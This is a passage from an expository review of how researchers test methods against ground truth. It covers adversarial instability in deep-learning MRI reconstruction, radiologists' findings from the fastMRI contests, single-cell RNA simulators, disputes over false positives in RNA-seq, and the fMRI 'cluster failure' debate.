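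Researchers were right to conclude from the phantom that the general idea works. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) notes that hospitals commonly use methods based on sparsity, but that clinical scans often use only twofold acceleration, far less than the phantom allowed. Noise and practical limits on sampling probably explain part of that gap.

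### Searching for instability

Neural networks raised a different concern, that a small change to the input might drastically change a reconstruction that looks excellent on ordinary test images. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) tested six published networks in three ways.

They searched for a tiny change to the image that would greatly alter the reconstruction. If *f* is the network, they looked for a change *r* such that

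‖f(y + A r) − f(y)‖ is large while ‖r‖ is small

They also added small but clearly visible details, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether these appeared in the reconstructed images. Finally, they gave the networks more measurements than in training, which ought to improve the image.

| Network and training images | Tiny changes | Added details | More measurements |
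|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP, brain MRI | Severe errors | Preserved | – |
| Deep MRI, heart MRI | Severe errors | Preserved | Better |
| MRI-VN, knee MRI | Severe errors | Somewhat blurred | No improvement |
| DAGAN, brain MRI | – | Badly blurred | Worse |
| Med 50, medical CT | Moderate errors | – | Worse |
| Ell 50, CT of ellipses | – | All lost | Much worse |

A dash marks a test that the researchers could not run or did not report for that network. AUTOMAP, for instance, accepts only one fixed sampling pattern.

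Ell 50, the network most relevant to phantoms, has the same design as Med 50, but its developers trained it only on images of ellipses. Every added symbol and letter disappeared from its reconstructions, which a test set of ellipses would not have revealed. Deep MRI reproduced letters and card symbols well although its training data contained neither, so a network can preserve a detail without training examples of it.

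Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable methods. They tested established sparsity-based methods on the same altered inputs, and those methods were almost unaffected. They acknowledged that harmful changes might be rare in practice, and that only large statistical tests could show whether they are.

### Were the older methods more stable?

The comparison was uneven, because Antun and colleagues had designed each tiny change to harm a particular network. A fair test would also search for the changes that most harm the older method. Genzel and colleagues did this for total variation and compared it with more than 25 trained networks, using simulated signals, images of ellipses and images of real knees. In every setting they found networks at least as robust as total variation.

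Darestani and colleagues reached a similar result with ten knee images. Changes designed for a network called U-Net hardly affected compressed sensing, as Antun and colleagues had found for other networks. But changes designed for compressed sensing harmed that method considerably and had only a mild effect on U-Net. They caution against ranking the methods on this evidence, because any search may miss the worst possible change and so make a method look more stable than it is.

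Older methods do have an advantage in theory. del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser (2022), in *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms*, study guarantees of the form

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ K ‖y₁ − y₂‖^β

where *x₁* and *x₂* are the reconstructions from two sets of measurements, *y₁* and *y₂*. If *β* is 1, the reconstruction changes at most in proportion to the data. This holds for classical methods that penalise squared values. For compressed sensing, it requires strict conditions on the measurements. A guarantee of stability is not a guarantee of accuracy either. A method that gave every patient the same image would satisfy the inequality with *K* equal to zero.

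Genzel and colleagues traced some of the instability to training on noise-free data. In a test on handwritten digits, the error of a network trained without noise rose sharply once the worst-case changes reached about 15% of the size of the measurements. Adding random noise during training prevented this. They suggest that training without noise may explain the earlier failures, but it can't explain all of them, because Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP's training data included noise.

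In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday and colleagues (2026) search for changes to the input that cause hallucinations, meaning important features that a network wrongly adds or removes. A successful search shows that a harmful change exists, but not how often a scanner would produce one. Random noise did little harm in Genzel and colleagues' experiments, but patient movement or a faulty coil can disturb a scan in less random ways.

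Changes that occur in practice are easier to interpret. Darestani and colleagues trained or tuned methods on fastMRI knees and tested them on 18 knee scans from another collection, with thinner slices and more noise. All the methods lost a similar amount of SSIM, and the best method on the old data was typically still the best on the new. The same was true when they moved from knees to brains or from brains to knees. But VarNet, the leading network, worked on the second knee collection only after the researchers adjusted the data's resolution by hand, and on some brain images the networks trained on knees failed to remove the artifacts caused by skipped lines.

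### What radiologists found in the fastMRI contests

The contests offer more direct clinical evidence, because radiologists examined the best entries. In *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020), seven radiologists compared knee reconstructions from the 2019 contest. Six radiologists judged brain images from the 2020 contest, which included a group of scans from manufacturers whose machines had produced none of the training data. All the entries they examined came from neural networks.

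| Contest | Average SSIM of the entries examined | Errors reported |
|---|---:|---|
| 2019, knees, 4× | 0.927–0.928 | A small bony growth was invisible in all four entries |
| 2019, knees, 8× | 0.898–0.901 | A torn meniscus was not properly visible in any of the four |
| 2020, brains, 4× | 0.959–0.964 | False blood vessels |
| 2020, brains, 8× | 0.942–0.952 | A bright line resembling a fluid-filled cleft, and smoothed detail |
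| 2020, other manufacturers, 4× | 0.913–0.940 | A false groove or vessel on the brain's surface |

Some of the 2020 entries turned an abnormality into something that looked like normal anatomy. This could be more dangerous than an obvious blur, because a radiologist can see that a blurred image is unreliable. Muckley and colleagues stress that the images with these errors had high SSIM scores. Several radiologists said they would not accept any of the entries for the 8× scans or for the scans from other manufacturers' machines.

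A small difference in file format caused much of the trouble with other manufacturers' scanners. GE scanners automatically discard some extra frequency samples that the Siemens scanners used for training had saved. Muckley and colleagues had found that this lowered a model's SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 if nobody adjusted for it. Most models did better on scans from Philips machines, which save the extra samples.

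The missing details in 2019 do not prove that neural networks were at fault. Knoll and colleagues point out that any method might have lost the bony growth at that acceleration, and no entry used an older method for comparison. The networks also handled one unusual case well, since none of the entries worsened the distortion that a metal implant had caused in the original image.

### Why a high score can hide a missing lesion

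A score averaged over the whole image gives little weight to a small structure. Suppose an image has 320 × 320 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and a lesion covers 10 × 10 of them. Method A is wrong by 0.05 at every pixel, so its mean squared error is 0.0025. Method B erases the lesion, which differs from its surroundings by 0.3, but is wrong by only 0.049 elsewhere, so its mean squared error is about 0.00249. Method B scores better, although a radiologist would much prefer A. SSIM uses a different formula but also averages over the image. For much the same reason, explained variance can stay high when a sparse autoencoder misses rare features.

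The scores are still of some use. In 16 of the 18 cases they examined in 2020, radiologists gave their best average rating to the finalist with the highest SSIM. Darestani and colleagues measured the error inside the affected areas of 22 knee images with known abnormalities. Ranking the four methods by this error gave the same order as overall SSIM, with VarNet first and compressed sensing last.

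These findings are compatible with the hallucinations. SSIM can be used to distinguish a much better method from a worse one, but a high score does not guarantee that a particular image is free of invented or missing structures. SSIM is also less informative when scores are close. At 4× in 2019, the top four entries differed by only 0.001 in SSIM, and the radiologists disagreed so much that three of the seven ranked one entry best while the other four ranked it worst. In the 22-image test, a low error inside the affected area also does not guarantee that a radiologist would notice the abnormality.

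In 2020, Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic way to detect hallucinations. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) still describes a pressing need for ways to reduce them. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), which studies how to assess hallucinations, cites those from the contest.

### From deleted lines to shorter scans

The contests show that leading networks can remove real abnormalities from images of patients and invent normal-looking structures, but not that any patient received a wrong diagnosis. With the complete scan as a reference, radiologists ranked the entries by overall image quality in 2019 and by how well they depicted abnormalities in 2020. Knoll and colleagues consider the 2019 contest's reliance on subjective quality ratings a substantial limitation, because the ratings did not test whether a radiologist would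 reach the same diagnosis from the accelerated image.

A reader study can test that by asking radiologists to interpret the images as they would in practice. Muckley and colleagues cite one that found 4× reconstructions of the knee clinically interchangeable with standard images. This is better evidence of clinical value than SSIM. It does not contradict the loss of a subtle growth in one 2019 case, since two sets of images can lead to equally good diagnoses overall even if they differ in some details. The finding does not extend to 8×, where the contest entries did much worse. Muckley and colleagues concluded that the limit for networks working on single slices lay between 4× and 8×.

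Both contests used retrospective undersampling, which leaves out some physical effects of a shorter scan. The scanner measures many lines from a train of echoes, and the signal fades during the train. If the scanner skips lines, it may measure the remaining ones at different points in that decay, which can change the contrast of the image. Deleting lines on a computer doesn't change when the remaining ones were measured. Muckley and colleagues say that scanner settings can usually compensate for this effect, but they had not shown that the results would be the same, and they advised researchers to confirm them with prospective scans before using the methods on patients. Good results in a reader study based on deleted lines would not settle this question either.

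## Single-cell RNA simulators compared with real data

MRI researchers can delete part of a complete scan and use the original as a reference. Researchers who study gene activity in single cells seldom have such a reference, so they often simulate whole datasets. They also have many real datasets, and three large studies have compared simulated data with them.

### Drawing a table of counts

Single-cell RNA sequencing produces a table of RNA counts, with a row for each gene and a column for each cell. The dataset in *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026) has 25,834 genes and about 1.2 million blood cells from 982 people.

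A typical simulator first estimates a mean *μ* and a dispersion *φ* for each gene from a real table. It then draws new counts from a negative binomial distribution, for which

variance = μ + φμ²

probability of a zero = (1 + φμ)^(−1/φ)

As *φ* approaches zero, this approaches the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A larger *φ* represents extra variation between cells. For a gene with a mean of 2 and a dispersion of 0.5, the variance is 4 and 25% of the counts are zero, compared with 2 and about 14% under the Poisson. Some simulators also set a fraction of the counts, chosen at random, to zero. If that fraction is 20%, the gene has 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40% zeros.

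Biologists disagree about which distribution is right for single-cell RNA counts. *Systematic evaluation with practical guidelines for single-cell and spatially resolved transcriptomics data* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites some studies that favour the negative binomial and others that favour the Poisson, and describes a continuing argument over the extra zeros.

To create a ground truth, a researcher might double the means of 200 chosen genes in half of the simulated cells. She then knows which cells belong to the second type and which genes distinguish it. Whether her table resembles a real one depends on several properties:

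- how steeply a gene's variance rises with its mean
- the share of zeros for each gene and each cell
- the library size, which is the total number of counts in a cell
- the correlations between genes, which a simulator largely loses if it draws each gene separately
- the differences between cell types, and between batches (sets of cells that a laboratory processed separately)

### Three comparisons with real tables

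Cao, Yang and Yang (2021), in *A benchmark study of simulation methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, introduced a testing framework called SimBench. They split each real dataset in half at random, fitted the simulators to one half and compared the results with the other, so a simulator could not do well by memorising its input. For each property, they measured the difference between the real and simulated distributions as

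T = ∫ [f₁(x) − f₂(x)]² dx

where *f₁* and *f₂* are smoothed versions of the two distributions. Crowell and colleagues mainly used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of real cells but only 30% of simulated ones have fewer than 2,000 counts, the distance is at least 0.3. Duo and colleagues combined eight measures and included spatial data, which also record where in the tissue each measurement came from.

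| Study | Simulators | Real datasets | Properties | Among the most realistic | Hard to reproduce |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 12 | 35 | 13 | ZINB-WaVE, SPARSim, SymSim | Relation between mean and variance, differences between patients |
| Crowell and colleagues | 16 | 12 | 14 | ZINB-WaVE, scDesign2, muscat | Correlation between cells, structure between groups |
| Duo and colleagues | 49 | 152 | 15 | SRTsim, scDesign3, ZINB-WaVE | Correlation between cells |

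ZINB-WaVE, which uses a negative binomial distribution with extra zeros, did well in all three studies. But the choice of distribution does not fully explain how realistic a simulator is, since the five most realistic simulators in SimBench each used a different statistical approach. SRTsim and scDesign2, two of the most accurate in the largest study, select one of four distributions for each gene.

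The most popular simulator, Splatter, ranked in the middle for realism on most properties. Crowell and colleagues found 13 published comparisons of analysis methods that used Splatter, while no other simulator appeared in more than three.

The simulators generally reproduced single properties, such as the share of zeros in each cell, better than relations between properties. None of the simulators in SimBench preserved variation between patients. Some research teams fit each cell type separately and treat it as uniform, although cells of the same type can differ between patients. Four of the 12 simulators produced almost no genes that differed between groups, however many the real data contained.

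More fundamentally, Crowell and colleagues found that most simulators could generate only one cell type or batch unless the user specified how others should differ from it. A few could estimate those differences from real data, but then nobody knows for certain which genes truly differ. Researchers therefore often have to choose between realistic differences and ones they know exactly because they specified them.

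Duo and colleagues scored simulators on how realistic their data were and, separately, on the quality of the built-in groups, batches and other known answers. Across the simulators, the correlation between the two scores was −0.01. The simulator Lun was the best at generating distinct cell groups and genes whose expression differs between them, but its data were not realistic. The score for known answers depends partly on how clearly the simulated groups separate, so a simulator can raise it by making cell types more distinct than they are in real tissue. This would also make the groups easier for a clustering method to find.

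### What the simulators do to a ranking

Most simulator users want to know which analysis method to choose, so Crowell and colleagues ran the same methods for two common tasks on real and simulated data and compared the results.

The first task was data integration, which removes differences between batches so that cells of the same type can be compared. An integration method should mix the batches without destroying other structure in the data. Crowell and colleagues tested six methods on eight real datasets and their simulated counterparts, using a score that combines both aims. The methods scored higher on simulated data than on real data, but the two sets of combined scores were well correlated. The correlation was much weaker for the part of the score that measures mixing.

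The second task was clustering, or grouping cells into types. Crowell and colleagues ran nine methods on eight real datasets and their simulated counterparts. They found the best match between each method's clusters and the known types, then calculated an F1 score. The scores were consistently higher on simulated data. The methods' rankings on real and simulated data were only weakly correlated, so the simulations were unreliable for choosing a clustering method.

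Crowell and colleagues think the simulated groups are too simple. If all cells of a type come from the same distribution, and types differ by a clean shift in some genes, most methods will find the groups. The methods then score almost the same, so small differences can decide their order. Method rankings also depended more on which real dataset a simulator had copied than on the simulator itself, at least among simulators of similar quality. Testing methods on several datasets is therefore probably more informative than simulating one dataset with several simulators.

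Errors in the real data's labels could explain part of the gap in scores. The labels came from the original studies, and a wrong label lowers the score of any method that groups that cell correctly. Any labels assigned with the help of a clustering program would also favour similar programs, a circularity that *Crafted experiments to evaluate feature selection methods for single-cell RNA-seq data* warns about. Label errors would not explain why rankings also differed between simulators.

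More realistic simulators did not necessarily produce method rankings closer to those on real data. Muscat was among the most realistic, but its rankings of integration and clustering methods agreed poorly with the real-data rankings. SPsimSeq was only average in realism, yet its ranking of integration methods agreed best with the ranking on real data.

The way researchers calculate overall realism may explain this. Crowell and colleagues averaged many properties, some of which carry nearly the same information. For example, a gene's average count and the share of cells in which it appears had a correlation close to 1. A simulator that gets one right will usually get the other right too, so the average counts the same success twice. Clustering probably depends more on the differences between groups, which make up only a small part of the average. Crowell and colleagues suggest using one property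 of genes, a few of cells and several of the overall structure, but they say nobody knows which properties matter for a given task. The realism checks on InterpBench, which compared weight sizes and the effects of disabling components, have the same limitation.

Some researchers have since checked rankings directly, with mixed results:

- *simPIC* simulates data on which stretches of DNA are open in each cell. Its developers compared ten methods for finding differences between groups of cells. Methods that first pool the cells of each sample did better as a group than methods that treat cells separately, as in an earlier study of real data. However, the two highest scores belonged to methods that treat cells separately.
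- *A robust workflow to benchmark deconvolution of multi-omic data* compares methods for estimating the mix of cell types in a sample. It reports that laboratory and tissue samples gave a ranking similar to the simulated one. The comparison left out methods that could not run on every real dataset, so it does not show whether the simulations would have revealed those failures.
- *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer* found that one leading method, DIABLO, stayed near the top on simulated data, while several others that had been competitive on real data fell behind. Disagreements between real and simulated results were more common than agreements.

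Whether a simulated ranking transfers to real data therefore seems to depend on the task. *Computational Study Protocol*, a plan for testing methods on data about microbes, calls for first simulating the datasets from an earlier benchmark and checking whether the simulated data lead to the same conclusions as the real data. Only after this check will the researchers compare methods on simulations with known answers.

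### Adding a known effect to real counts

Gerard (2020), in *Data-based RNA-seq simulations by binomial thinning*, avoids modelling the background by starting with a real table of counts and removing some at random to create a known difference.

Suppose a researcher randomly divides 20 samples of the same tissue into groups A and B. One gene averages 10 counts per sample. For each of that gene's counts in group B, she tosses a coin and keeps the count only if the coin lands heads. A sample with 12 counts might keep 5 or 7, and the group's average falls to about 5. The gene now has a known twofold difference between the groups. She leaves most other genes unchanged, so a method that reports a difference in one of those genes has made a false discovery.

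Thinning also keeps the counts realistic. If a count follows a Poisson distribution with mean *a*, and each unit of it survives with probability *b*, the new count follows a Poisson distribution with mean *ab*. For other distributions, the new variance is

b² × old variance + b(1 − b) × old mean

A negative binomial gene with a mean of 10 and a dispersion of 0.5 has a variance of 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60. After thinning by half, its variance is 15 + 2.5 = 17.5, which matches the negative binomial formula for a mean of 5 and the same dispersion, 5 + 0.5 × 25. Dividing every count by two would give a variance of 15 and turn odd counts into fractions. If the real counts follow some other distribution, thinning still halves the mean, but Gerard cautions that the relation between mean and variance may no longer be what a researcher assumes.

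Gerard compared thinning with powsimR, a simulator that draws negative binomial counts. He used bulk RNA sequencing, which gives one count per gene for a whole tissue sample instead of for each cell. He randomly split muscle samples from 564 people into two groups and added differences between the groups to a quarter of the 18,204 genes. The difference between the groups was the largest source of variation in the powsimR data but only the fourth largest in the thinned data, because the real samples already differed in many unknown ways.

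He then generated 500 smaller datasets with each method, using 10 people at a time, and tested three programs that look for genes whose activity differs between groups. Each program had a target false discovery rate of 5%, meaning that on average 5% of the genes it reports should be false. Both kinds of data led to the same main conclusion, that voom-limma kept to this rate but DESeq2 and edgeR did not. But the share of false discoveries varied much more among the thinned datasets than among the powsimR ones, and was often far above 5%. A researcher who used only powsimR would have been too confident about any single result. However, the programs estimated the size of the differences more accurately on the thinned data.

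With thinning, the background comes from real data, but the researcher still invents the effect. Crowell and colleagues doubt that changing the average expression of chosen genes by a fixed factor resembles a true biological difference. Thinning also can't identify the true types of the cells in a table, so it does not solve the labelling problem in clustering.

### The dispute over false positives

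Researchers can also shuffle real data so that no true difference remains. Li, Ge and colleagues did this in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods* (2022), using bulk RNA data from 109 tumour samples, 51 taken before an immunotherapy and 58 during it. Before the shuffling, DESeq2 had reported 144 genes that differed between the two conditions and edgeR had reported 319, but only 36 genes were on both lists.

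Li and colleagues shuffled the labels "before" and "during" among the samples 1,000 times. This produced null data, like that used to test brain imaging methods, so any gene a program reported was a false positive. In 85% of the shuffled datasets, DESeq2 reported more genes than it had in the real data, and edgeR did so in 79%. Of the 319 genes edgeR had reported in the real data, it reported 194 again in at least half of the shuffled datasets. The frequent false positives included many genes involved in immunity, so a biologist could easily have mistaken them for an effect of the treatment.

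Both programs assume negative binomial counts. Li and colleagues found that the genes most often reported by mistake fitted this distribution poorly and had extreme counts in a few samples. Data drawn from a negative binomial distribution would not have exposed this problem. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test compares only the order of the counts, so one extreme sample has little influence on it.

Shuffling every label removes all true differences, so it cannot measure how many of them a method would find. Li and colleagues therefore made semi-synthetic datasets from 12 other large collections. They chose genes that all six methods they compared had detected with very high confidence, and left the counts of half of these genes unchanged. They shuffled the counts of all the remaining genes among the samples, separately for each gene. Only the Wilcoxon test consistently kept its false discovery rate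 at the intended level, and Li and colleagues recommended it for large samples.

Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024) found an artifact in the second experiment (*Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*). Sequencing machines produce more reads from some samples than from others, so researchers normalise the counts before comparing samples. The simplest way is to divide each count by its sample's total. The example below shows how this division affects the counts after someone has shuffled only some of the genes.

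| Average per sample | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counts from unchanged genes | 100 | 300 |
| Counts from all shuffled genes | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 400 |
| Counts from one shuffled gene | 10 | 10 |
| The same gene as a share of the total | 5% | 2.5% |

The shuffled gene has the same average count in both conditions, but normalisation creates a twofold difference. Real programs use more careful formulas but can still produce this artifact. A method that detects the difference is correct about its input, yet the benchmark counts the detection as an error.

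The comparison was also uneven because Li and colleagues ran five methods with normalisation and the Wilcoxon test without it, although they reported normalising the data for the Wilcoxon test too. When Hejblum and colleagues ran the Wilcoxon test on the same normalised data as the other methods, it also produced too many false discoveries. They then normalised the counts before shuffling them, which controlled the false discovery rate on the full dataset for the Wilcoxon test and three of the other methods, including dearseq, which members of their team had developed.

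In *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) accepted that the comparison had been biased. They confirmed the effect with a new simulation, in which the Wilcoxon test had a false discovery rate of 3.5% without normalisation and 7.9% with it, against a target of 5%. However, they kept their recommendation. When they ran all six methods without normalisation, the Wilcoxon test still controlled false discoveries most reliably, while the faster version of dearseq needed about 40 samples per condition.

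Neither remedy tests the methods quite as researchers use them. Hejblum and colleagues point out that nobody would analyse real data without normalising it. Ge and colleagues object that normalising first produces non-count values, which DESeq2 and edgeR cannot accept unless modified. Thinning avoids this problem because every remaining count stays in its original sample. The case for preferring the Wilcoxon test to dearseq is therefore much weaker than it first appeared, especially since dearseq can handle more complex experiments.

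The artifact does not affect the first experiment, in which Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of whole samples. Each sample kept all its own counts, so normalisation worked as usual. Hejblum and colleagues agree that this experiment is less problematic and share the concern about DESeq2 and edgeR.

Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, tested whether outliers caused the false positives. They lowered any count above a gene's 93rd percentile to that percentile. On shuffled data, this reduced the average number of false positives by 99.8% for edgeR and 98.2% for DESeq2. EdgeR then came close to the intended error rate, while DESeq2 still exceeded it.

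Ge and colleagues replied with data drawn from negative binomial distributions, which contain no such outliers. Both programs still made too many false discoveries, with or without the cap on high counts. Ge and colleagues suggest the programs may estimate the dispersion inaccurately, but did not test this. The failure is harder to excuse than one on messy real data, because these data met the programs' own assumption about the counts.

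## False positives found with real null data in brain imaging

Researchers in genomics made null data by shuffling the labels of real samples. Brain imaging researchers can instead scan people who are not doing a task, much as interpretability researchers can use randomised networks. When standard software was tested on such scans, it often detected task-related brain activity where there was none.

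### From scans to a map of activity

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks the oxygen in the blood, which changes when nearby neurons become active. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks about 3 mm across, and measures each of them every two or three seconds. In a simple experiment, a volunteer might tap her fingers for 30 seconds, rest for 30 seconds and repeat. For each voxel, the software then fits

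signal(t) = constant + β x(t) + noise

where *x(t)* is the rise and fall that the task should produce, and *β* measures how strongly the voxel follows it.

To combine people, the software corrects for head movements, warps each brain to fit a common template, and blurs the images slightly. A one-sample test asks whether the average *β* in a voxel differs from zero across *n* people:

t = (average of β) / (s / √n)

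where *s* is the standard deviation of *β* between people. A two-sample test asks whether the average differs between two groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers.

The software repeats the test for every voxel. Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014), in *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, put the usual number at about 50,000. If no voxel has a real effect, a threshold of p < 0.05 will still mark about 2,500 voxels as active, and p < 0.001 will mark about 50. Researchers therefore try to control the familywise error rate, which is the probability that the whole map contains at least one false positive. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of 50,000 voxels would have to reach p < 0.000001. This threshold is too strict because neighbouring voxels behave alike, which means the tests are not independent. As a result,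 it misses many real effects.

Many early fMRI studies did not correct for multiple comparisons. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, they commonly used a threshold of p < 0.001 at each voxel. Even among 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012, 41% reported no formal correction, as Yeung notes in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (2018). In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues demonstrated the danger by scanning a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Without a correction, a few voxels in the fish's brain appeared to respond to the photographs. With standard corrections, none did, so the experiment gave no reason to doubt studies that had used them.

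### How cluster inference works

The most popular correction looks at groups of neighbouring voxels:

1. Choose a cluster-defining threshold, such as p = 0.01 or p = 0.001, and keep every voxel that passes it.
2. Join neighbouring voxels that passed into clusters.
3. Work out how large the biggest cluster would be if there were no effect, and find the size that chance would exceed in only 5% of studies.
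4. Report the clusters that are larger than this.

A weak effect that covers a wide area can pass this test even if no single voxel in it would survive a Bonferroni correction.

The third step is the difficult one. With 50,000 voxels and a threshold of p = 0.01, about 500 will pass by chance. Real noise is similar in neighbouring voxels, partly because of the blurring, so these voxels form clumps, whereas most would be scattered around the brain if the noise in each voxel were independent. The size of the clumps depends on how far the similarity extends.

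Two of the three main software packages, SPM and FSL, calculated the answer with random field theory, a set of formulas for smooth random images. The third, AFNI, simulated it by generating random noise, blurring it and recording the clusters that appeared. All three assumed that the noise was equally smooth throughout the brain and that its correlation fell with distance along a Gaussian curve:

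correlation at distance d = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

If *σ* is 5 mm, the correlation is 0.61 at 5 mm, 0.14 at 10 mm and only 0.01 at 15 mm.

Testing these methods on noise simulated with Gaussian blurring is an inverse crime, because the noise has exactly the shape that the methods assume. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, an early version of their study, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) noted that researchers had mainly validated fMRI statistics on simulated data, probably because real scans are expensive. A large test on real noise became possible once laboratories began to share their scans.

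### A pretended task

In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) ran 3 million group analyses on scans of 499 healthy people at rest, collected in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu. They analysed each scan as though the person had been doing a task, using invented timetables that either alternated 10 or 30 seconds of activity with equal periods of rest or contained short events a few seconds apart. They then drew random groups of people and tested for activity in one group or a difference between two. For each combination of settings, they ran 1,000 analyses and counted how many had at least one significant result. A correct method should give about 50, or 5%. With 1,000 analyses, anything between 3.65% and 6.35% is consistent with that.

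The highest false positive rate was 70%. Cox, Chen and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, objected in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017) that this worst case was a poor summary, and gave typical ranges instead. The first two rows of the table use their ranges for the standard methods in the three packages.

| Method | Familywise error rate, which should be 5% |
|---|---|
| Clusters, threshold p = 0.01 | Mostly 20–40% |
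| Clusters, threshold p = 0.001 | Mostly 5–15% |
| Single voxels, random field theory | About 5% or lower |
| Permutation test, two groups | About 5% |
| Permutation test, one group | About 5% in many settings, but up to 40% |

A rate of 70% means that 70% of the null analyses contained at least one false cluster. This rate does not give the share of published clusters that are false, because a real experiment may also contain many true effects.

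In the 2015 version, Eklund and colleagues also tested an informal rule that many researchers used instead of calculating a correction. The rule keeps clusters of at least 10 voxels (80 cubic millimetres) at a threshold of p = 0.001. With one exception, the software found at least one such cluster in 50–90% of the null analyses.

They then looked at real experiments in which people performed tasks such as judging rhymes. In one, a cluster had a corrected p-value of 0.018 under random field theory but 0.249 under a permutation test. The inflated significance therefore also appears in task data, although nobody knows whether that particular effect is real.

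### Why chance clusters were larger than expected

Eklund and colleagues found that the correlation between voxels in the real scans followed the Gaussian curve at short distances but had a much longer tail. Distant voxels were therefore more alike than the theory predicted, so chance could produce larger clusters. This also fits the effect of the threshold. The clusters left by a strict threshold are small, so only the correlation at short distances matters, but a loose threshold leaves wide clusters whose size depends on the tail.

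The second assumption also failed. The data were smoother in some parts of the brain than in others, and false clusters appeared most often in the smoother parts, especially the posterior cingulate, a region near the back of the brain's midline.

Cox and colleagues tested the first explanation by replacing the Gaussian curve in AFNI with one that could have a longer tail. Every false positive rate fell, which is good evidence that the assumed shape caused some of the excess false positives. The rates for the timetables with long blocks of activity remained above 5%, so the shape did not explain all of the excess.

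AFNI also had a bug in its simulation, which mishandled the edges of the image and so underestimated how large chance clusters could be. The AFNI team fixed the bug in 2015, after 15 years. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected headlines claiming that the bug could invalidate 15 years of research. Cox and colleagues found that fixing it lowered the error rates by no more than about 3–5 percentage points at the looser threshold and 1–2 at the stricter one. SPM and FSL did not have the bug and produced similar error rates, so it cannot explain the main result.

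### Permutation tests

A permutation test uses the scans to estimate how large clusters can get by chance. Suppose a researcher compares 10 patients with 10 healthy people. If the two groups do not differ, the labels "patient" and "healthy" are arbitrary, and she can assign them in any of 184,756 ways. She picks a few thousand of these at random, repeats the group analysis for each and records the largest cluster every time. The p-value of a cluster found with the original labels is the share of reassignments whose largest cluster is at least as large.

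Reshuffling keeps each person's map intact, so the reshuffled analyses have the same long-range correlations and uneven smoothness as the original, and the test needs no formula for either. The test does assume that people are interchangeable if there is no effect, which is reasonable when they are independent of one another. This is why it worked in all the two-group comparisons.

A single group has no labels to shuffle, so the researcher reverses the sign of each person's whole map at random, turning increases into decreases. This is valid only if the errors are symmetrical around zero, and the one-group results suggested that the errors in some of the scans were asymmetrical.

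Cox and colleagues added a permutation test to AFNI and found that its error rates were within the expected range in their two-group tests, but they doubted that it could handle every complicated design.

### The replies

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argued that the study actually supported random field theory. The formula for cluster size is an approximation that holds only for high thresholds, so they were not surprised that it failed at p = 0.01. They suggested that a cluster with more than one peak is a sign the threshold is too low. When they repeated a two-group test on the Beijing scans with a threshold of p = 0.001, the error rates were acceptable.

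They were right that the threshold matters most, but researchers had been using the low threshold. It was the default in FSL, and in a review that Eklund and colleagues cite, about 65% of FSL studies had kept it. The approximation also cannot explain why AFNI failed at p = 0.01, because AFNI uses a simulation, which should work at any threshold if its noise is realistic. AFNI estimated smoothness differently from the other packages, which may have contributed. But its results improved with a longer tail, which suggests that the simulated noise was unrealistic.

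Flandin and Friston's reassuring result may also depend on voxel size. They used 3 mm voxels, close to the resolution of the original scans, while Eklund and colleagues used the software's default, which resamples the images to 2 mm. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) resampled 47 other resting scans to several voxel sizes, down to 1 mm. Resampling to smaller voxels adds no new measurements, but the corrected p-values fell steadily, on average to less than half their original size. Mueller and colleagues worried that a researcher could keep shrinking the voxels until a result became significant. They did not run thousands of group analyses, so their experiment does not show how much of the disagreement over error rates comes from voxel size.

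Cox and colleagues called the original conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". They noted that the rates were much lower with strict thresholds and short events, and that even the recommended permutation test had reached 40% in some cases. This is a fair criticism of the emphasis on 70%, but the typical range they reported at p = 0.01 is still four to eight times the nominal rate.

The letter *Reevaluating "cluster failure" in fMRI* (Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada, 2017) can help readers judge which clusters in older papers to believe. It reanalyses the real task data with a permutation method that controls the false discovery rate instead of the familywise error rate, and concludes that nearly all clusters found with a threshold of p = 0.001 are trustworthy. Of those found with p = 0.01, only clusters with an original corrected p-value below 0.00001 were consistently reliable. The letter presents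 this cut-off as a first attempt at guidance, and it rests on a small number of experiments.

### How many studies were affected

The 2016 paper stated that its results questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the entire literature. A correction by Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) withdrew that sentence. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols wrote that he regretted the number and worked out a better one from surveys of published papers:

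| Step | Share | Papers left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers that mention fMRI | – | 40,000 |
| Contain original data | 80% | 32,000 |
| Correct for multiple comparisons | 59% | 18,880 |
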